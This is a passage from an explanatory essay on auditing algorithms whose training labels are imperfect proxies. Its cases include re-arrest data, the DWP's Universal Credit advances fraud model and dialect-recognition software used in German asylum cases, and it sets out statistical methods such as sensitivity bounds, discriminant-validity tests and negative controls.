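In words, otherwise similar people are arrested more in some neighbourhoods but offend less there. Developers can calculate the covariance involving arrests from their data, but the one involving offending needs information they don't have. When the researchers applied their idea to 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, they had to simulate the offences, and whether the neighbourhood belonged in the model depended on what they assumed about its effect on crime.

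Arrest is an imperfect measure of offending even for violent crime, which police are less free to ignore. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues studied police records of violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Black and white offenders had different chances of arrest, but the size and even the direction of the difference varied with the circumstances of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely from place to place. A developer therefore can't repair the label with one correction for race. The records also omit crimes that nobody reported.

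The same label affects research on fairness. Computer scientists test fairness methods on criminal justice datasets, including data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In a 2021 analysis cited by Guerdan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found several biases in the outcomes recorded in these datasets. A method that equalises a model's errors between Black and white defendants in such data equalises errors about re-arrest, but errors about reoffending may remain unequal. Coston included a criminal justice example in her 2026 test of discriminant validity.

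### A fraud model and its caseworkers

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests. An employee reviews the high-scoring ones and decides whether to pay.

Fraud requires intent, which a claim form doesn't record. According to Coston, DWP trained its model to predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, a label that covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. The department's own descriptions vary. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom-of-information requests about its systems. In one reply, DWP said the model flags claimants' requests for "a high risk of incorrectness" and does not flag them for fraud investigation. But DWP's December 2025 transparency record,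 *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. According to the record, the label is based on the outcomes of past advances, but DWP doesn't specify which outcomes count and withholds the description of the training data.

DWP first analysed the live model's fairness in February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP had blacked out the details. In July 2025 DWP published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), with figures for the year to March 2025. The first column of numbers here compares how often the model referred each group to an employee, and the second compares how often those referrals were "correct".

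| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
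| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 applies to people over 65, who made only 0.1 per cent of the requests, so the result for people aged 55 to 65 is more informative. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people in the comparison group, and the referrals were much less likely to be correct. People in this age group were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be checked and then paid anyway. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for older claimants and promised to retrain it.

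DWP was satisfied with the results for couples and for people reporting an illness because both ratios were below 1 in each case, which is a weak standard. The model referred couples nearly as often as single people, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. DWP treated the result for non-UK nationals as a reason for retraining, although their share of correct referrals was almost the same as that of UK nationals.

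In all these comparisons, DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused to pay the advance. Elsewhere, the assessment calls such requests "confirmed to be fraudulent". But a refusal does not stop the person from asking again, or automatically end their claim for the benefit. If employees also refuse honest people who can't produce the right document, those referrals count as correct too. The similar figures for UK and non-UK nationals are reassuring only if employees judge both groups by the same standard and both find it equally easy to prove their circumstances.

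Other organisations have trained models on their own past decisions with bad results. Coston mentions St George's Medical School, whose admissions program learned from earlier selections to screen out women and ethnic minorities, and Amazon, whose recruiting program marked down applications from women's colleges. DWP sensibly guards against a related problem by mixing high-risk requests with a control group and not telling employees that a model made the referral, so the score can't lead them to refuse.

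DWP estimates, again by counting refusals, that the model finds fraud about three times as well as a random control sample. It has no independent measure of fraud. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that DWP runs no random checks to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. It infers the total value of this fraud from wider statistics and puts it between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals.

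The harm to honest claimants also seems limited, at least for those who are eventually paid. Their median delay was one day. A day's delay may matter to someone with no money for food, but it is far less serious than a wrong decision on asylum.

The dispute is now about nationality. In August 2026 the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain closed its inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the watchdog that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but it doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. That can happen if other inputs are related to nationality, and the American health software likewise didn't use race.

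DWP is also extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all decisions. A minister's answer a month earlier, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), described these reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect". Inaccuracy is the right label for that purpose, but it becomes misleading if officials later treat a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

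### Pain that the X-ray grade doesn't explain

Sometimes the doubtful label comes from experts. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a 0-to-4 scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade might miss something inside the knee.

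Pierson and colleagues tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a neural network on X-rays to predict the patients' own pain reports rather than the radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would also have accounted for only 9 per cent. The predictions of the network trained on pain reports accounted for 43 per cent.

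In 2021 Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from the knee itself. But in 2024 Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from the same research project to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did better than chance. Knees presumably don't show what people avoid eating or drinking, so the networks must have picked up other clues, such as differences between clinics or X-ray machines. A network that predicts pain could use similar clues. The 2021 result is good evidence that the standard grade leaves out something related to pain, but weaker evidence about what that is.

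### Exam results for language models

The doubtful quantity for language models, such as those behind chatbots, is often the test score. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and describe the results as evidence of abilities such as reasoning or medical knowledge. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks had no agreed definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. A model that has the ability can also score low for other reasons, such as failing to give the answer in the required format.

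An experiment by Bean and other researchers shows that a model's score can be a poor measure of the ability people care about. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and others didn't recognise the right suggestion among several.

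The models dated from 2024, and today's are much stronger, so these percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the gap came partly from the conversation between person and model, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

### How close are these cases to dialect and nationality?

The health software has the most in common with dialect evidence. In both cases the label can be correct, and the error falls on a particular group, either patients with poor access to care or applicants who grew up in exile. A patient's file contains a good deal of information about her health, so a model trained on a different label could make better use of it. The same is true of the X-rays. But a recording may contain nothing to distinguish a Syrian woman from a Lebanese woman who grew up on the same street. If BAMF retrained DIAS with nationality as the label, its output for the two women would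 still be a guess, probably whichever nationality was more common among similar voices in its data.

Re-arrest is a poor parallel for this step because the police help to create the label. It is a much better parallel for the next step, the risk of persecution, if past asylum decisions are used as the label.

In both the benefits case and the dialect case, the label is too broad, because "inaccurate" includes honest people and "Levantine" includes Lebanese and Jordanians. But a wholly accurate claim can't be fraudulent, since fraud requires something false, whereas someone who doesn't speak Levantine Arabic can still be Syrian, since Syrians from Deir ez-Zor may speak a different dialect.

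The German and British figures also share a weakness, because both use officials' judgements to measure how a tool performs. BAMF records whether an official thought the DIAS report supported the applicant, and DWP records whether an employee refused the payment. DWP at least hides the model's role from the employee, while a BAMF official has the dialect result before the interview.

Pierson and colleagues could improve on the experts' label by asking the patients, but an asylum office can't do the same because the applicant's statement about her nationality is what it is trying to check. Like the medical exams, BAMF's recognition rates measure the software alone, although in practice an official has to interpret the result.

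## How can the mismatch be found when the true answer is known for some people?

The audit of the American health software was able to compare spending with illness because the hospital had records of both. BAMF could run a similar check on applicants whose nationality it can establish without analysing their speech. Hospitals also eventually learn which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so researchers have tested a widely used sepsis warning system against those results. Liu and colleagues report that it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

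### Writing down the question

An auditor should begin with a target question that has a right and a wrong answer, such as "Is she a Syrian national on the day she applies?" The question "Where is she from?" is too vague because it could refer to a birthplace, a childhood home or a passport.

The auditor then lists the inferences that lead from the recording to that answer and, for each inference, collects a fact about every person. For nationality, these facts are the dialect experts hear, where the person lived at each age, and the nationality itself. Without the residence history, an auditor might discover that a label misleads officials but not whether the cause was a family's move or a dialect that crosses a border. The later inferences, about risk and the right to protection, need a different kind of test because a passport doesn't record what would happen to someone on return.

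### Finding people whose nationality is known

An authenticated passport is the best evidence of nationality. Manzotti suggests other evidence, including a person's place of birth, parents' nationality, attempts to get documents and access to rights that a state reserves for its nationals. An auditor could accept a combination of these if whoever judges them has not seen the DIAS report.

A linguist's report can't serve as the correct answer, because it also relies on speech. According to the German government, 160 of the 292 reports that BAMF ordered in 2017 confirmed the origin the official suspected. These figures don't show how often the official and the linguist were both wrong.

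Officials' own entries are no better. By November 2018, officials at BAMF's Heidelberg centre had recorded that the DIAS report supported the applicant in 352 of 354 cases, while those in Eisenhüttenstadt had done so in only 51 of 112, according to the Bundesregierung. The applicants differed, since half of those tested in Eisenhüttenstadt were Sudanese or Chadian and almost none in Heidelberg were. But the software's average error rate at the time was about 15 per cent, and at that rate about 53 of Heidelberg's 354 recordings would have been labelled wrongly. Officials there must have either had unusually easy recordings, accepted many wrong labels as close enough or seldom entered unfavourable results.

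To get suitable recordings, BAMF could ask applicants with valid passports, whom it doesn't normally test, to volunteer to describe the same picture over the same telephones. It could also use recordings of people who took the test without papers and handed in a passport later. The Bundesregierung mentioned such late passports in 2022 as a reason why its counts might change. BAMF keeps recordings until ten years after a case is finally closed, so it may already have the ones it needs for this second approach, if data protection law allows that use.

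Relying on passports that arrive late can overstate the rate of unfavourable reports, because an unfavourable report gives people a reason to send for a passport. Suppose DIAS reports fail to support 250 of 1,000 genuine Syrians. If 40 per cent of those 250 later produce a passport, but only 20 per cent of the other 750 do, the sample will contain 100 people with unfavourable reports and 150 with favourable ones. The rate of unfavourable reports will be 40 per cent in the sample, compared with 25 per cent among all 1,000.

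BAMF also cannot simply ask applicants' governments for the missing information, because EU law forbids authorities from contacting an alleged persecutor in a way that would reveal that someone has applied for asylum.

### Scoring each recording twice

Each recording needs two scores. One compares the software's output with the dialect that experts hear, and the other compares the conclusion an official would draw with the person's nationality. Here are invented results for 1,000 Syrians with authenticated passports, assuming that the official expects Syrians to speak Levantine Arabic:

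| Where they grew up | People | Dialect correct | Report supports "Syrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Syria | 800 | 720 (90%) | 720 (90%) |
| Eastern Syria, near Iraq | 100 | 85 (85%) | 10 (10%) |
| Egypt | 100 | 85 (85%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 740 (74%) |

The last column shows that the software misleads officials about nine in ten people from the two smaller groups, and that most of these mistakes come from correct labels. An auditor who saw only the dialect score would conclude that the software worked about equally well for everyone, because that score hardly differs between the groups.

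A sample of Syrians can't show how often the software would support a false claim to be Syrian. To measure that, the auditor needs recordings of people with Lebanese, Iraqi or Egyptian passports, and must check whether each report would have supported a Syrian claim. But Iraqis who apply as Iraqis may not sound like Iraqis who pose as Syrians, who may have practised or chosen Syria because they already sounded Syrian. People who later correct a false identity, as some did after the Dutch amnesty, would be a better test, but there are few of them.

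### Choosing the groups

The auditor should check error rates separately for people whose dialect is likely to be a poor guide to their nationality. On Verfassungsblog, Beck names people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries on a long journey. People who grew up abroad should be included too. The groups should depend on facts such as home town and age at departure, because sorting people by how they sound would build the software's assumption into the test. The auditor should also define the groups before seeing any results, because dividing a sample in fifty ways will probably produce a group with a high error rate by chance.

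In 2017, members of the German parliament asked how reliable DIAS was for people of different sexes, ages and social dialects. The government replied that the training recordings came from speakers of different sexes and ages, and that the pilots had revealed no unintended discrimination. It gave no error rates for any group. It also said that nobody had compared the extended pilot's results with what applicants said about their origin, so it is unclear how BAMF would have noticed such discrimination.

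### How many people does a small group need?

To estimate an error rate *p* within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

people from the group. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95 per cent of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If the auditor expects an error rate of 30 per cent and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 people.

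| Expected error rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

An auditor with no idea what to expect should plan for 50 per cent, which requires the most people.

These numbers are for one group, and a random sample will include few people from a small group. If people from a particular border area make up 2 per cent of applicants with passports, the auditor would have to record about 16,150 applicants to get 323 of them. That is more than the number of times BAMF used DIAS in 2021. The auditor would need far fewer recordings if they sought out people from the area, then gave them less weight when calculating an average for all applicants.

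A smaller sample is still useful if the auditor reports how uncertain the estimate is. With 30 people and 9 errors, the estimate is 30 per cent, give or take about 16 points. That range includes both 20 and 40 per cent, but not the 90 per cent in the invented table. If there are no errors among 30 people, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent. The formula assumes that each person adds independent information, so ten members of one family who speak alike should count for fewer than ten.

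### Comparing with simple rules

An error rate means little until the auditor compares it with the rate officials could achieve without the software. The simplest alternative is to accept every claim, which did better in the earlier example of a thousand applicants than relying on even a perfect dialect classifier. In a sample of Syrian passport holders who say they are Syrian, accepting every claim is always right, so no software could do better. A fair comparison therefore has to include false claims, in about the proportion officials see in practice. Since nobody knows that proportion, the auditor should repeat the comparison for several plausible values.

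Without DIAS, BAMF would decide using an interview with no dialect report, rather than accept everyone. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual", from Johnson and Zhang, for how an organisation would decide if it had no model. In a study of housing vouchers, Johnson and Zhang found that agencies ranked applicants by categories that reflected several competing aims, such as health needs and ties to the local community.

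BAMF could test this by giving officials old interview records of people whose passports arrived later, with all mention of the passport removed. Half the officials, chosen at random, would also see the DIAS report. If they identified nationality no better than the others, the report would have added nothing to the interview, even if its recognition rate was high. The experiment would not show whether seeing the report before an interview helps officials ask better questions.

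### When people with papers differ from people without

DIAS is mainly for people without valid papers, so results for passport holders may not apply to the people it is used on. An army deserter may not dare to ask a consulate for a passport, and a family that fled when the children were small may never have got passports for them. Passport holders may also be more likely to come from cities, where passport offices are nearby. People who claim a false nationality have a reason to hide their real passports, so false claims should be more common among those without papers.

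Reweighting can correct for some of this. The auditor measures the result in each group and then combines the groups in the proportions found among the people whom BAMF actually tests. In the invented table, 80 per cent of the sample grew up in western Syria, 10 per cent in eastern Syria and 10 per cent in Egypt. If the proportions among Syrians without papers were 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the share of reports supporting them would be

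0.60 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.15 × 10% = 58%

instead of 74 per cent.

This works only if people with and without papers get similar results within each group. Suppose most passport holders from eastern Syria come from towns, while most people without papers come from villages with a different dialect. If the auditor recorded only "eastern Syria", no choice of weights would correct the error. More detailed groups would help, but each would need its own sample of perhaps a few hundred people.

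The weights are also uncertain, because for people without papers, BAMF often has only their own account of where they grew up, which is part of what it wants to check.

Some groups have no passport holders, so weighting can't account for them. Syria stripped many Kurds of citizenship after a 1962 census. A 2011 decree let some of them and their descendants regain it, but others remain stateless and can't have a Syrian passport. The target question for them is former habitual residence, so an auditor would have to find other evidence of where they lived, such as school records, and report their results separately.

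### The Prentice criteria

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can't wait for the outcome they care about. A trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, for example, because blood pressure changes within weeks. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate S could replace a clinical outcome T in a trial of a treatment Z. Statisticians usually list his conditions as four:

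- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- The treatment affects the clinical outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T)
- The surrogate and the clinical outcome are related: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
- Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the clinical outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The fourth is the hardest to meet. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had already been reduced by the drugs. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but also harmed the heart in ways that counting those beats didn't reveal.

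For a dialect label Y and nationality Y\*, a similar condition would replace the treatment with a fact about the person's background, G:

P(Y\* | Y, G) = P(Y\* | Y)

Dialect fails this condition. Among people who speak Egyptian Arabic, those with Syrian parents are far more likely to be Syrian than the others. Dialect does meet the third condition, since it is related to nationality, but that alone is not enough. An auditor can check the equation in a sample of people whose nationalities are known, but finding no difference is weak evidence that it holds if the groups are small.

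The parallel is closer if the treatment is a new version of the software, the surrogate is its recognition rate, and the outcome that matters is correct findings on nationality. In 2023 the German government reported that training had raised the recognition rate for Arabic dialects to about 87 per cent. This is an improvement in the surrogate, but it doesn't show whether officials then made fewer mistakes about nationality. A label that works for one group of applicants can also fail for another, as a surrogate can when it is used for a different drug.

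The analogy has limits. Researchers can randomly assign patients to a drug, but not applicants to a childhood in exile. Prentice was also concerned with whether a treatment works on average, while an asylum official has to decide about one person. A surrogate could be good enough for judging averages and still predict poorly what happens to a particular patient.

### What has been published

Nobody appears to have published a test of dialect or accent software against verified nationality. The test the German government described in 2018 checked only the dialect. A year earlier, BAMF had collected 3,681 recordings in under three months, but the government said it had not recorded how often DIAS agreed with linguists' reports on the same people. In 2023 the government said BAMF did not count how many DIAS cases led to such a report. BAMF's unpublished 2024 evaluation may have included a comparison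 with nationality. The eight Dutch amnesty cases are closer to such a test than anything published so far about DIAS, but they concern human analysts rather than software.

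## How can the mismatch be tested when the true answer is never observed?

An auditor can use passports to check conclusions about nationality, but not predictions of persecution. If an office protected someone, the auditor can't observe what would have happened to them at home, a problem known as selective labels. The auditor would also have few true answers for the people the office refused, because it rarely hears from those who have gone home, and those in prison or in hiding are the least able to report.

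Some tests need only records that are related to the true answer. Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model on one proxy and check how well it predicts others that experts consider reasonable. For example, a child welfare agency may record confirmed allegations, new referrals, hospital stays and placements in foster care. If a model trained on one of these also predicts the rest, it has probably learned something they have in common. But that common factor could be how much contact a family has with the authorities, which can put the family in all four records whether or not a child is in danger.

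### Predicting the wrong outcome

Coston's test of discriminant validity compares how well a model predicts a permissible proxy, which is a reasonable stand-in for the target, with how well it predicts an impermissible proxy, which it isn't supposed to predict.

The auditor first turns the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, using a group of people set aside for this step. The same score might mean a 65 per cent chance of good grades and a 97 per cent chance of being white. She then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, which penalises giving a low probability to what turned out to be true. A common one is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.11 if p was 90 per cent and 2.30 if p was 10 per cent.

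The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one:

H<sub>0</sub>: E[L<sub>impermissible</sub>] ≤ E[L<sub>permissible</sub>]

L is the loss and E is the average over the population. If the data would be very unlikely under this hypothesis, the auditor rejects the hypothesis and the model passes. When there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks all the outcomes by loss for each person and checks whether the impermissible one tends to have higher losses.

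The procedure limits the chance that a model passes when the null hypothesis is true, usually to 5 per cent. It sets no limit on the opposite error, so a good model can fail because the sample is too small. Coston therefore treats failure as inconclusive and recommends collecting more data.

### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible outcomes were race (recorded as white or non-white) and gender.

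The model passed the test for gender but not for race. It predicted race (AUC 0.89) better than first-year grades (AUC 0.63), the outcome Coston had trained it to predict. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) For 91 per cent of people, the loss was lower for race than for any permissible outcome.

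Coston also trained a version with a method meant to remove information about race. It failed the test just as clearly, even though its AUC for race was only 0.64, close to its 0.62 for final grades and 0.65 for the bar exam.

The second trial used COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Purely for illustration, Coston took re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome and tested it against being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. The scores clearly failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the limit, adjusted for testing two hypotheses, was 0.025. Coston concludes that the evidence doesn't establish discriminant validity for either, which is a weaker claim than saying that COMPAS merely identifies young or Black defendants.

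### What a useless model would score

There is an objection to these results that Coston's paper doesn't consider. Even a model that knows nothing about anyone can have a low loss if nearly everyone has the same outcome. Suppose it gives every person the same probability, equal to the base rate b, which is the share of people with the outcome. Its average log loss is then

L<sub>0</sub> = −b ln(b) − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

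About 93 per cent of the law school applicants were white, which gives a no-skill loss of 0.25 for predicting race. Half had first-year grades above the median, which gives 0.69 for predicting grades. The loss for race would therefore be 0.44 lower than for grades even if the model contained no information about either.

If each applicant had tossed a biased coin that lands heads 93 per cent of the time, no model could predict the result from test scores. But the loss would be about 0.25, and the law school model would fail the test with the coin toss as the impermissible outcome.

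The paper reports the actual gaps in loss, so readers can compare them with the gaps that base rates alone would produce. For COMPAS, the calculation takes its base rates from the widely used version of the data, where about 45 per cent of defendants were re-arrested and 21 per cent were under 25.

| Comparison | Gap with no information | Gap Coston reports | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades and race | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06, pointing to race |
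| Re-arrest and age under 25 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03, pointing to re-arrest |

Base rates account for most of the first gap and all of the second. The conclusion about race still holds, and the AUCs, which don't depend on base rates, support it. The result for age reverses, because the COMPAS scores reduce the loss slightly more for re-arrest than for age. These differences are calculated from rounded figures, so they don't show that COMPAS would pass a corrected test.

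Coston does discuss base rates, but as a reason for calibrating each outcome separately. An appendix shows that without this step the law school model would wrongly pass the test for race. Calibration makes the probabilities correct on average, but an outcome that occurs 93 per cent of the time still has a different no-skill loss from one that occurs 50 per cent of the time. Another appendix replaces log loss with squared error and gets the same results. This doesn't answer the objection either, because base rates alone would produce a squared-error gap of about 0.185 between grades and race, close to the reported gap of 0.19.

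The clearest sign of the problem is in an appendix on family income. About 8 per cent of applicants were in the highest income category. The model was nearly useless at identifying them, with an AUC of 0.54. It still failed the test because its loss was lower for income than for final grades in 92 per cent of cases, which is also the share of applicants outside the top category. A program that gave everyone an 8 per cent chance of a high income would do about as well.

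So far the objection has been that the test is too strict, which matters less because failure is officially inconclusive. But the same problem can also make the test too lenient. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants would suffer persecution, and the impermissible outcome is gender, split evenly. A model with no skill at predicting either would have a loss of 0.20 for persecution and 0.69 for gender, so it would pass without any information about which applicants are in danger.

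Comparing each loss with its own no-skill value, L<sub>0</sub>, would help. The auditor could subtract the loss from L<sub>0</sub>, or calculate the share of L<sub>0</sub> that the model removes, and then test whether the improvement is larger for the permissible outcome. The two measures can disagree when base rates are very different, because a very rare or very common outcome leaves less loss to remove. The auditor would have to choose one measure in advance and work out a significance test for it.

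### How wrong would the labels have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor assumes that some share of the labels are wrong, works out the best and worst results compatible with that assumption, and then raises the share until the conclusion could change.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this to COMPAS. They assumed that every recorded re-arrest was a real offence but that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Measured against recorded re-arrests, the AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If the hidden reoffenders made up 5 per cent of white defendants, the true AUC could be between 0.63 and 0.76. If they made up 12 per cent, enough to equalise the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants, it could be between 0.51 and 0.84.

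They also looked at how much hidden reoffending could change a finding about fairness. In the records, a given COMPAS score meant much the same risk of re-arrest for Black and white defendants. A standard test would have detected a difference if just 20 people, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being arrested. In data from Pennsylvania, a tool they had built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but the apparent overestimate could disappear if 6.9 per cent of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

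The same method works for a model of persecution. In this invented example, an office has returned 1,000 people and has records of 40 who then suffered persecution. The model had rated 30 of them as high-risk and missed the other 10, so it appears to miss 25 per cent. Now suppose that h more people suffered persecution without anyone recording it. By the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues derive, the true share of missed cases lies between

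10 / (40 + h) and (10 + h) / (40 + h)

The lower value applies if the model rated all the hidden cases high-risk, and the upper value applies if it rated none of them high-risk.

| Hidden cases | Lowest share missed | Highest share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 17% | 50% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The office can't say that the model finds most victims unless there are fewer than 20 hidden cases, or 2 per cent of the people returned. The calculation can't show whether there were that many, so someone who knows the country has to judge whether the office could have missed half as many cases as it recorded.

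These bounds cover only the people the office returned. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, officials protected 500 and returned 500, of whom 20 suffered persecution. Without assumptions about the protected group, the share of all 1,000 who would suffer persecution if returned could be from 2 to 52 per cent. If the office assumes that the people it protected were in at least as much danger as those it returned, the lower limit rises to 4 per cent, but the upper limit stays the same.

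*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that can handle several such problems at once. The user draws a diagram of how the recorded data differ from the data they want, and chooses a measure of the error, such as the probability that the proxy differs from the true outcome. After the user adds any other assumptions, the program searches for the highest and lowest results consistent with these inputs.

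They used it on common datasets for fairness research. In one, they allowed up to 5 per cent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing, and the data could no longer rule out the largest possible difference in error rates between groups. A measure that compared only how often the model selected people from each group was less affected, since it doesn't use the outcome.

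When bounds are wide, analysts may be tempted to add assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues found that the bounds for COMPAS became much narrower, and one error rate could be calculated exactly, once they assumed that label errors were unrelated to a person's other characteristics. But if police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, this assumption is false and the precision is misleading. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones produce the result.

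Researchers can also test a method by adding errors to data whose true answers they know. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this can lead to overconfidence if real errors follow a different pattern from the added ones.

### Dialect from silence

A negative control is a check for an effect that shouldn't exist. For example, an influenza vaccine shouldn't prevent broken bones, so if vaccinated people break fewer bones, they probably differ from unvaccinated people in some way that also distorts the results for influenza. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires that a control used to detect bias have no causal link that could produce the effect, and that it be open to the same bias as the result under study.

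The pauses in a recording make a good negative control for dialect software because they come from the same telephone and room as the speech, but the speaker's dialect has little effect on the line noise in them.

In *Arabic Dialect Identification*, Bořil, Sangwan and Hansen (2012) used a simple classifier to identify the dialect of telephone conversations in Gulf, Iraqi, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic from the Linguistic Data Consortium. Its average accuracy on speech was 82.0 per cent. When they trained and tested it on silence instead, its accuracy was 83.3 per cent, and it identified every silent Egyptian segment correctly. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The consortium had acquired each dialect's recordings in a separate project, so each collection had its own line characteristics and noise. Correcting for the average sound of the line made little difference to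 the result for silence.

When the test was repeated on a collection that used the same recording set-up for every dialect, accuracy on silence fell to 24.7 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Error rates for a more advanced system that analysed speech sounds rose from 7 or 8 per cent to around 30 per cent on this collection. Some of that rise may have another cause, because the second collection labelled Syrian and Palestinian speech separately, and the two are hard to tell apart.

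This matters for DIAS because the same consortium supplied most of its training recordings. It isn't public whether these include the collections that Bořil and colleagues tested, or how BAMF corrected for differences between collections. If DIAS had learned to recognise the collections, it would do well on test recordings from the same sources. But in use, every applicant speaks over BAMF's telephones, and the software might favour the dialect whose training recordings sound most like those phone lines. BAMF has added its own recordings to the training data, which should reduce this risk.

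Medical researchers have found the same problem. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes programs that detected the disease from silent parts of recordings in a widely used collection. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) examined five other collections. In one for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, the model had an F1 score of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. In a collection of people who stutter, a model identified the recording location from silence with a score of 0.89.

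The effect was less clear in some collections. With the same method, the score for one Parkinson's collection was 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, so about three were available for testing. Silence is also a less reliable control for illness than for dialect, because a disorder that affects breathing could be audible between words.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that an unexpected effect in a negative control may come from a different bias than the one suspected, and that two opposite biases can cancel each other out. A real effect can also go undetected in a small sample. Bots and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance what they will count as no effect. They cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3 per cent explained why the control should share the bias of the main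 result.

### A hypothetical test of dialect software

BAMF could use several of these methods on DIAS. The design below and all its numbers are hypothetical.

For the first control, the auditor would train a model similar to DIAS on only the pauses in the recordings behind the official recognition rate. DIAS itself might reject silence because it checks how long a person has spoken. With 60 recordings of each of the five Arabic dialects, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, give or take about 4.5 points. A result of 50 per cent would mean that the model can identify dialects from the recordings without any speech, and that the official rate might be too high for the same reason.

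For the second control, 300 volunteers would describe the usual picture while the equipment sent each person's speech over two office telephone lines at once. The words and the voice would be identical, so any difference in the label would come from the line. The auditor would set a limit beforehand, such as label changes for 3 per cent of speakers. If the label then changed for 30 people, or 10 per cent, the software would fail this control.

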